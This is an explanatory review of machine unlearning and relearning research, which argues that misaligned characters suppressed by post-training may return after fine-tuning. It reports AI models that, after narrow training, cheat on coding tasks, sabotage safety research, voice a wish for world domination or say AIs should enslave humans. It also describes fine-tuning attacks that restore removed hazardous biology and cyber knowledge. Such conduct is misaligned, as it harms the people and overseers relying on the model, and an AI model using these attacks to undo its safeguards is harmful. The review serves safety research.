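# Relearning after machine unlearning as evidence that suppressed characters in language models can return

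## Unlearning, relearning and the argument from knowledge to character

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its developers build it in stages. In pretraining, they use a very large collection of documents to adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next word from the words before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, promoting helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Post-training is largely fine-tuning, as are most of the changes that researchers or customers later make to a finished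 model.

Machine unlearning tries to take something back out. Its strictest definition comes from data deletion, where a person or a court asks a company to remove certain material and the company wants a model that behaves as if the material had never been there. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it as follows. Let D be the training data. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set R is the rest of D. Unlearning succeeds if the new model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on R alone:

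Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained one, L is the spread of models that randomness in training produces, and τ is a tolerance. The distance may compare weights or behaviour, but the reference is always the retrained model.

Work on hazardous knowledge mostly lacks that point of reference. The WMDP benchmark, a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security, scores unlearning by how far a model's accuracy falls. It uses no defined subset of the training data and no retrained model. Yoon and colleagues would call this suppression of a capability and reserve the word "unlearning" for actual deletion. Most of the safety literature, however, uses "machine unlearning" for any further training or editing meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. In this usage, the forget set is the material that the method targets,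 and the retain set is material on which performance should stay unchanged.

The most common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of text in the forget set. Because this can wreck a model if unchecked, developers usually add a second term to protect the retain set and minimise L_forget + λ·L_retain, where λ sets the strength of the protection. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text towards a random vector and keeps its activity on other text near the old values. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classifies methods by their intended effect, with gradient ascent as attempted removal and RMU as attempted suppression. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent as suppression too, because it works on output probabilities. The survey gives them some support, since it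 finds neither a theoretical guarantee nor direct evidence that gradient ascent removes anything.

Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves the structure that produced it in the weights. After removal, bringing the behaviour back takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. The usual way to tell the two apart is relearning, which means fine-tuning an unlearned model and checking whether the unlearned material returns. The results have mostly pointed to suppression. Ren and colleagues cite work in which unlearned models recovered the material even though the fine-tuning data did not contain it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that methods based on fine-tuning "typically mask rather than eliminate capabilities". *DETER* (2026) still describes unlearning after pretraining as often brittle, with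 performance on the target domain recovering after relatively little further training.

### Characters and the persona selection model

Pretraining teaches a model about people as well as facts. To continue a speech, a quarrel or a novel, the model has to predict what a particular speaker would say next, and it gets better at this by learning how different kinds of people tend to talk and act. A character, which many papers call a "persona", is a consistent pattern of values, aims and manner that a language model can enact across topics. It is made up of dispositions such as toxicity or flattery, which are tendencies to behave in one way across many prompts.

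Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found some evidence that characters are part of a model's internal structure. They prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles and recorded the internal activity that went with each. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from evaluator, consultant and analyst at one end to ghost, hermit and leviathan at the other. The researchers named it the Assistant Axis. They found a very similar axis in base versions of some of these models, already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches, which suggests that the assistant borrows from roles the model had before any post-training. Pushing the activity away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. Long therapeutic or philosophical conversations moved it in the same direction without any intervention,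 and Anthropic describes the models as "only loosely tethered" to the assistant. Prompts can therefore still bring out other characters after post-training, but these results do not show that one of those characters could become the model's default.

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed a theory of how post-training acts on these characters. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short statement of the theory, post-training refines and fleshes out the assistant character, for example by establishing that it is especially knowledgeable and helpful, but roughly within the space of characters that pretraining created. In terms of probability, pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over the characters the assistant might be. Each training example then acts as evidence, raising the weight of characters who would have given that reply and lowering the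 weight of those who would not.

The theory accounts for some odd results. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. According to the theory, cheating is evidence that the assistant is subversive or malicious, and such an assistant would do other bad things. When Anthropic explicitly asked for the cheating in the training prompts, Claude did not express a desire for world domination, presumably because cheating on request doesn't suggest malice.

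If post-training works this way, it lowers the weight of a malicious character but does not necessarily delete it. This is an inference from the theory. The theory's proponents are confident that it captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but they are unsure how complete it is, because post-training might also give a model goals and agency that belong to no character. They are also unsure whether the theory will continue to hold. Models learn the characters in pretraining, but post-training grew substantially during 2025, and models with much more of it may behave less like characters. Both doubts bear on whether undesired behaviour can "return", since a goal created by post-training was never among the base model's characters.

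### Emergent misalignment

The cheating result is an example of emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant replied only with code containing a security flaw, without any comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on separate test tasks. Unexpectedly, it also answered harmless questions unrelated to programming by asserting that AIs should enslave humans or by giving dangerous and illegal advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure rose to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1.

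In *Emergent Misalignment*, the first report of the phenomenon, Betley, Tan and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with several controls. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests ("jailbreak" fine-tuning) did comply, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the user's messages to ask for it explicitly, for example for educational purposes, and these models did not show the effect either. Since the assistant's replies were identical in the two datasets, the code alone cannot explain the difference. The new requests changed what the code implied about the assistant, and Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning drives the result. They used ten training runs with different random seeds for the insecure-code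 models and six for each control.

The percentages deserve less trust than the contrast between groups. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that evaluations in this area use anywhere from fewer than ten to around fifty questions, so a reported rate depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. Betley and colleagues' main set has eight. They also found more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled the training data, such as when they asked for answers as Python code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore proposes a stricter definition, which requires both the prompts and the harmful content to lie outside the fine-tuning domain. It also requires a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, which excludes models that have merely become incoherent.

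Other evidence fits the idea that the misaligned character was in the model before fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that control emergent misalignment. Turning up one of these features in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The paper also ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This tracing is indirect because the documents came from an open corpus that stood in for the models' undisclosed training data.

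### From facts to characters

These pieces combine into an argument:

1. Unlearning stops a model from showing certain knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights, and brief fine-tuning brings it back.
2. Post-training acts on characters by the same kind of weight update that unlearning applies to facts.
3. Models learned undesired characters in pretraining, as they learned facts.
4. Therefore undesired characters remain in the weights after post-training, and brief training can bring them back.

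Different people have put forward different parts of the argument from knowledge to character. Barez and colleagues, among many others, make the claim about knowledge. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* starts from the premise that undesired characters come from pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Ngo suggested in 2024 that models may learn a superposition of personas, and that quite different ones may become active outside the chatbot setting. Giordani (2025) comes closest to the conclusion in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, with the hypothesis that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the effects of earlier alignment training and lets the model's "original, unaligned behaviors" re-emerge. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests more tentatively that later training may overwrite safety-relevant behaviour, and that what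 then appears may in some cases resemble patterns inherited from pretraining.

The second premise is stronger than it may look, because unlearning and ordinary post-training share some methods. According to Yoon and colleagues, the methods that papers call unlearning include training a model to answer "I don't know" and training it to prefer refusals over the unwanted answer. Both are ordinary post-training techniques with a different target. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) also supports the premise. It tested existing unlearning methods on characters and found that suppressing particular answers can leave the persona active.

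However, the same kind of update may affect facts and characters differently. Facts come with a forget set, at least in principle, whereas nobody can list the documents that taught a model to be malicious. Yoon and colleagues make a related point about requests to "forget harmful behaviour", which depend on what someone counts as harmful and not on a set of data. There is thus no obvious retrained model to compare with, which makes the removal of a character harder to define. Barez and colleagues argue that value alignment emerges from a model's broader knowledge and capabilities, so that targeted removal of knowledge cannot reliably change it. If a malicious character is spread across everything a model knows about people, post-training is unlikely to have deleted it. But further training might then rebuild the character out of ordinary knowledge, which is not quite the same as a suppressed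 character coming back.

### Return, new teaching or damage

A bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning has at least three possible explanations. The behaviour may have already been in the model but suppressed, and fine-tuning brought it back. The fine-tuning data may have taught the model the behaviour from scratch. Or fine-tuning may have damaged the safeguards from post-training without favouring any particular character. These explanations can all be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions.

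If earlier training left a residue in the weights that speeds a behaviour's return, a model that once had the behaviour should need less training to show it than an otherwise identical model that never had it. A return should also bring back details that the new data does not contain, such as other facts from the forget set or other habits of the same character.

A model learning a character for the first time should have no such head start. Behaviour that goes well beyond the training data does not by itself show that a character has returned. In emergent misalignment, for example, models fine-tuned on flawed code talk about enslaving humanity, which the code never mentions. This could be a return, but the model could also have generalised from the code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different misaligned fine-tunes converge on a shared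 internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data better. A model may therefore learn general malice from narrow examples because it is the easiest lesson to draw from them. The main evidence for a return has to come from comparison with a model that never had the character.

If harmless fine-tuning had the same effect, damage to safeguards would be the more likely explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites several studies in which benign fine-tuning weakened safety training, and concludes that experiments need controls for the general degradation fine-tuning causes. Another sign of damage would be a model that had moved back towards its base version. Giordani tested for this in the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B family by measuring the probability each version assigned to a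 harmful answer to a question about the model's wishes. The base model and the misaligned model gave it similarly high probabilities, while the ordinary assistant version gave it a much lower one. Giordani also computed the weight updates that the insecure and educational datasets would cause, and found them often unrelated or even opposed, although the assistant's replies were identical. The evidence covers one model family, and Giordani does not claim that the analysis of updates is definitive causal proof. Resemblance to the base model would also be expected if a suppressed character had returned, so it does not by itself indicate damage.

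Two results from Betley and colleagues count against damage to post-training as the full explanation. Their insecure-code models still typically refused explicitly harmful requests, which would be odd if the safeguards had simply worn away. They also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no post-training to damage. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the post-trained version under the same test. The base model trained on secure code did not. Because the base model answered everything with code, the team had to embed its questions in the source of a small web application. It is unclear how well the difference between the base and post-trained versions holds in other tests.

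The base-model result is also a problem for the simplest version of the return hypothesis, in which post-training suppresses a character and fine-tuning brings it back, because a base model has had no post-training to suppress the character. The result is still compatible with fine-tuning selecting a character that the model learned in pretraining. An experiment to test whether fine-tuning selected the character or taught it would ideally use a model that had never encountered a villain, but a model trained on web text almost certainly has. Facts are easier to test, because an experimenter can choose ones that the model has certainly never seen.

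## Two experiments that separate recall from new learning

Many early relearning tests could not show whether a model had recalled an answer or learned it from the new data. Researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on part of the forget set and counted the steps or examples it needed to regain its accuracy. But they had no agreed threshold for how few steps would suggest recall, and the model could have inferred the test facts from the training facts. Two experiments, one on language models and one on image classifiers, avoid these problems in different ways.

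### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but suppose that history had gone differently and the training documents had all given 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights should end up the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning method. The method removes the fact if and only if

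I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

In one experiment, researchers split a set of facts at random into two parts, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers to T and test it on V. Because the unlearning method treated T and V alike, whatever stops the model from answering questions about T probably affects V as well, and training on T may undo it for both. T does not contain the answers to V, so if those answers return, they must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

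This reasoning fails if training on T helps a model answer questions about V. For example, if T included Franco's death in 1975, a model could work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain, and a correct answer would show inference rather than recall. Deeb and Roger therefore require facts that share as little information as possible. Training on T should not raise accuracy on V in a model that never learned either. Because the facts are independent, they can also train on most of the dataset without worrying that they are reteaching the rest.

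They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T)

If the original model answers 80% of V correctly after this training and the unlearned model answers 72%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing, which in this example is a recovery rate of about 31%.

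Three of the four datasets contain facts that the model learned in pretraining. Years pairs major twentieth-century events with their dates. MMLU is a broad exam benchmark. Deeb and Roger grouped its subjects into ten categories with little overlap, so that T and V came from different categories. For WMDP-Deduped, they cut the WMDP benchmark's 3,260 questions on biology and cyber security to 785 by removing questions that test a skill and questions that resemble each other. The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. No model could know these in advance, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. In every dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

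Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested these unlearning methods on it: RMU, gradient ascent with a term to protect the retain set, and training on random incorrect answers. For unlearning, they wrote the facts as plain sentences, but they used multiple-choice questions for the later training and testing, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in any format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

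For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method, so most of what the methods seemed to have erased was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger also tested a model provided by RMU's developers, and training on T restored most of its lost accuracy.

Deeb and Roger weakened the protection of the model's other knowledge to check whether that protection had made the unlearning methods too gentle. On Years, they made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, but accuracy on the unlearned facts was still high after training on T. The facts often came back even with no protection at all.

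#### Facts from fine-tuning

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after either gradient ascent or training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger also tested a model that had never learned the birthdays, a control that the other datasets lack. Training it on T brought its accuracy on V to 31.2% at most. A recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, so two of the methods left the model doing little better than one that had never known the facts.

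Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, though, and the result changed when they corrected an error in it. An earlier version of Random Birthdays accidentally included a few names twice with different birthdays, and training on T recovered the information with that version. They removed the duplicates after a reviewer's question, but do not explain why a few repeated names made such a difference.

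Another of Deeb and Roger's experiments shows that fine-tuned facts can be hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays untouched. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on the others, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83%. The retraining test can therefore detect hidden facts when they are known to be there, at least in this artificial case.

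A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not uncover V, even though V was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger therefore describe their test as stricter than earlier ones, but not as a guarantee of removal.

The difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts matters for research on characters. Researchers often study bad behaviour in model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. These models learn the behaviour in fine-tuning, as with the invented birthdays. If such behaviour is easier to remove than behaviour from pretraining, experiments on model organisms will make post-training look more thorough than it is. This is only a possibility, because the evidence comes from a single dataset and the result for RMU was contrary.

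### A model that never saw the forget set

Deeb and Roger's conclusion about pretrained facts depends on their choice of independent facts. They could not compare the unlearned Llama with one that had never been trained on text about the twentieth century, because pretraining such a model would cost far too much. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison with small image classifiers, which could be retrained from scratch.

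Their main model was a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, which they trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplanes. The forget set was 500 images, taken either from the airplanes alone or from all ten classes. Siddiqui and colleagues applied a range of unlearning methods to the trained model. They also trained a new model from the same random starting weights on everything except the forget set. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model in the same way and compared their accuracy on the forget set. An ideal method would satisfy

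Acc_F(A(M_U)) ≤ Acc_F(A(M_RS))

where M_U is the unlearned model, M_RS the model retrained from scratch, A the fine-tuning and Acc_F the accuracy on the forget set.

The retrained model is a very strong control because Yoon and colleagues use it as the reference point in their definition of successful removal. If fine-tuning teaches something useful about the forget set, the retrained model can learn it too. The control also addresses the possibility that unlearning damages a model's general ability and fine-tuning merely repairs it. Repair might bring an unlearned model up to the level of the retrained model, which is undamaged and never saw the images, but it should not take it any higher.

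The choice of images mattered because any competent classifier recognises an ordinary photograph of an airplane, whether or not it trained on that photograph. When the forget set consisted of typical or randomly chosen images, the retrained model already classified nearly all of them correctly, which left nothing to measure. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used published scores to pick atypical images, which a model usually gets right only if it has trained on them.

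On atypical airplanes, several unlearning methods lowered accuracy to around 50%, about the same as the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone, with no images from the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% for the most vulnerable methods, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. The retain set could not have taught the unlearned models to classify those images, because the retrained model would then have improved too.

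They also added 10 or 100 images from the forget set to the fine-tuning data and measured accuracy on the rest of that set. When the forget set was airplanes, the retrained model improved slightly as more images were added, because learning some atypical airplanes helps a model recognize others. This improvement is new learning, and the control shows how large it is. When the forget set came from all ten classes, the retrained model hardly improved even with 100 images, but many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100% accuracy.

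The pattern held on CIFAR-100 and on the higher-resolution Imagenette, although the gap was smaller on Imagenette. After fine-tuning on Imagenette's retain set, the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. A model unlearned with SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, but it had forgotten less before fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once and report no error bars because, they argue, the differences are large. That is reasonable for a jump from 50% to nearly 100%, but less so for the finer rankings between methods.

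Recovery was somewhat weaker when the retain set was replaced with new images from the same distribution. Images the model originally learned alongside the forget set seem to aid recovery more than unfamiliar ones. Language models can also recover unlearned knowledge from harmless text, but it is harder to tell recall from inference without a retrained model for comparison.

A common privacy test, the membership-inference attack, did not detect the problem. In this test, an attacker tries to guess from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training data. The attack was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, which had never seen the images. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Yet SCRUB was among the methods whose accuracy came back almost completely.

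#### Which weights have to change

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that predict how well an unlearning method resists relearning. They found two, and the more reliable was L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the original weights and the unlearned ones. Methods that left the weights close to the original were generally the easiest to reverse.

The other property was linear mode connectivity, which they measured by mixing the original model's weights with another model's in varying proportions and testing the mixtures. Performance collapsed in mixtures of the original and retrained models, which suggests that the two are separate solutions. It did not collapse in mixtures of the original model and the one unlearned with SCRUB.

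Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to push the weights further away. One adds random noise to all the weights and fine-tunes on the retain set. With this method, accuracy on the forget set rose only from 45.8% to 58.6% in a relearning test on CIFAR-10. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. A method that explicitly maximises distance resisted relearning well on ResNet-18 but became vulnerable on the larger ResNet-34, where they had kept the old settings.

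Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, brought the control back to language models by using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious people. Since the facts are invented, a model fine-tuned only on the retain set has never seen the forget set. Chen and colleagues scored how much of the forgotten text each model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged over forget sets of three sizes. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-1B:

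| Model | Before relearning | After training on retain data | After training on forget and retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The last column gives the strongest evidence. Training that included forgotten material taught the control model almost nothing but raised the RMU model's score from 0.105 to 0.742. Some of the increase for gradient ascent may be repair, since that method had badly damaged the model's general performance and fine-tuning restored it. RMU had done much less damage, so repair cannot explain much of its recovery. On the larger Llama-3.2-3B, retain data alone restored little after RMU (0.054 to 0.123), but the mixture again raised the score to about 0.75.

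The TOFU facts were learned in fine-tuning and came back after gradient ascent, which is hard to reconcile with the low recovery that Deeb and Roger found for birthdays. But the two experiments used different models, scoring and training, and the TOFU facts were not chosen to be independent of one another. It is still unclear whether fine-tuned facts are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

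Chen and colleagues also found that distance predicts resistance poorly in language models. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount of recovery was only −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Their own measure looks at which weights moved. Fine-tuning can only change a weight if the data activates its input, so a change to weights that respond to forgotten text but not to retained text should survive training on retained text. They calculate

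FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where D is the squared change in each weight, F and R are the weights' relative importance for forgotten and retained text, and cos measures how well two patterns line up. FRAG reached a correlation of −0.78. It still reached −0.74 without the models that Chen and colleagues had made with their own pruning method, while distance fell to −0.10. FRAG mainly separates methods that target a few weights from those that change nearly all of them, and it is much less useful for ranking methods of the second kind. The argument behind it also weakens if the new training includes forgotten material.

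### Why training on one fact restores another

These results don't explain why, in Deeb and Roger's test, training on T brings back V if the facts in the two sets are unrelated. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on the model's representations, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a text.

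They recorded these representations in Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the numbers vary most. A handful of dominant components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. For each component, they measured how much of the change from unlearning a later round of training had reversed:

Recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r) / (h_u − h_o)

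Here h_o, h_u and h_r are the representation's positions along that component in the original, unlearned and relearned models. If unlearning moves a value from 10 to 2 and relearning moves it back to 9.2, the ratio is 7.2/8, or 90%. This ratio describes internal activity, unlike Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which compares accuracies.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient ascent, RMU and several other methods. They also derive it from a simplified model of training, in which

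Recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·n)

where σ² is the variation along the component, n the number of relearning steps and c a constant. By this formula, a component with a hundredth of the variation takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. The derivation treats training as approximately linear, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

The dominant components carry features that many texts share, such as topic and sentence structure, while the minor components carry more of what is specific to each text. This would explain why training on T restores V. The facts are independent, but the method hid them by disturbing something they share, and training on T repairs it for all of them.

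If the account also applied to characters, it would be a reason to expect suppressed characters to return. A character affects a model's answers on many topics, so post-training might suppress it through the same kind of shared features. Training the model on a few of the character's habits could then revive the others. However, Xiao and colleagues tested only facts, and a character may not have the same internal structure.

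#### How far recovery can be lowered

Xiao and colleagues used their account to design minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the loss mostly targets the minor ones. They added MCU to existing methods and tested it with Deeb and Roger's division into T and V. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike their old values as possible. CIR filters the most common patterns out of each weight update, and SAM searches for weights at which small changes make little difference. The table gives percentage accuracy on V after training on T. Guessing would give about 25%.

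| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

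Gradient ascent fails as badly as it did in 2024, but the best combinations do far better. On WMDP-Cyber, the original model scores 32.6 points above guessing. Relearning restores about 94% of that margin after unlearning with MLP Breaking alone, but only about 20% when MLP Breaking is combined with CIR and MCU. The model's score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, is 64.7, compared with 65.1 before unlearning.

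MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. It barely helps without CIR, and on WMDP-Cyber the combination of CIR and SAM leaves less to recover. Xiao and colleagues interpret CIR in similar terms, as a filter that steers changes towards directions that relearning reverses slowly, so its success may support their explanation even if it is weaker evidence for their method. A more direct test compared MCU with versions that removed the same number of middle-ranking or random components. On WMDP-Cyber these ended at 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as CIR without MCU, so removing the dominant components seems to be what matters.

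The advantage also held under a stronger attack, in which Xiao and colleagues trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activity on T. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber rose to 58.6% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, but only to 28.7% with CIR and MCU. Few attackers would have the original model, which this attack requires.

Low recovery under these attacks does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, or compression of its weights, could bring the facts back. They also had no comparison model that had never learned the facts. Their theory predicts slow recovery along minor components rather than removal, so knowledge that takes a hundred times as long to return may still be there.

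## Recovery of hazardous knowledge from harmless text

Deeb and Roger brought back forgotten facts by training on other facts from the same forget set. A developer could make that harder by keeping the forget set private. In benign relearning, however, the training text is harmless and does not contain the forgotten material, so anyone could obtain it. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for an unrelated purpose might restore the forgotten material by accident.

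Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether harmless text could restore hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark. They made two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, unlearn the benchmark's collections of text on biological and cyber attacks. For the relearning text, they picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, such as what influenza A is. They made sure these paragraphs did not directly answer any test questions.

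The test consisted of 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, so the models had to write their own answers. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. Hu and colleagues also tried unlearning methods that trained only a small set of added weights. The original Zephyr scored 5.92, three such methods lowered this to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

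GPT-4 scored how well each answer responded to the question, so a score of 6.2 does not mean that 62% of the answers were correct. The unlearned models often wrote broken text, so some of the improvement must be regained fluency. Hu and colleagues also had no model that had never seen the hazardous material, so they could not check whether such a model would improve after the same training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applied benign relearning to knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent a database of facts as lists of numbers, and found that even a model retrained without the forgotten facts showed recovery.

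Two experiments with Harry Potter are less open to this objection. In the first, Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearn it. They next trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which GPT-4 had written without text from the excerpt. Given the first half of a passage, the model reproduced much more of the second half than it had after unlearning. Facts about the characters cannot teach a model the exact wording of a novel, so the wording must still have been in the weights.

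In the other experiment, the relearning text came from the forget set, but without any sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model had answered "Emily". After relearning, it answered "Hermione Granger" again. This kind of recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning.

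Hu and colleagues could easily restore a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions after RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences properly. The choice of test can therefore affect whether knowledge seems to have returned.

### General web text

The relearning text in these experiments was harmless but still about influenza or Harry Potter. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) instead used OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. They tested RMU and LLMU, which is a version of gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

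| Model and method | Subject | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | Biology | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | Biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3, LLMU | Biology | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | Biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | Cyber | 42.0 | 14.3 | 41.8 |
| Zephyr, RMU | Cyber | 42.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3, LLMU | Cyber | 46.6 | 1.0 | 47.1 |
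| Llama 3, RMU | Cyber | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 |

All eight scores ended within two points of the original, which would be a strange coincidence if the models had been learning biology and computer security from scratch, though a general web corpus probably contains some of both. Doshi and Stickland got a similar result when they made the models unlearn biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles.

Scores can fall below 25%, the level of guessing, because unanswered questions counted as wrong. After LLMU, Zephyr left many of the biology questions unanswered, but 68.9% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The questions it answered may have been easier than average, but the result still fits Doshi and Stickland's conclusion that the methods train a model to filter out certain questions without removing the information. The evidence for a filter is weaker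 for RMU, since only 39.1% of the answers Zephyr gave after it were correct.

### Topic or sentence form

If general web text is enough, it is unclear what the new text has to share with the forgotten material. Hu and colleagues first suggested, using an artificial example, that the two need to be related. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn some of the lists. Further training on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark" still brought "Mark" back. The pair returned in every test after enough training if it had occurred seven times in the original data, but never returned if it had occurred only once. Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning makes each word less likely but does not break the associations between words, so reviving one word can revive another.

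They then varied the new text. Training on lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and training on gibberish restored it in 9%. Without further training, the pair did not return in any test.

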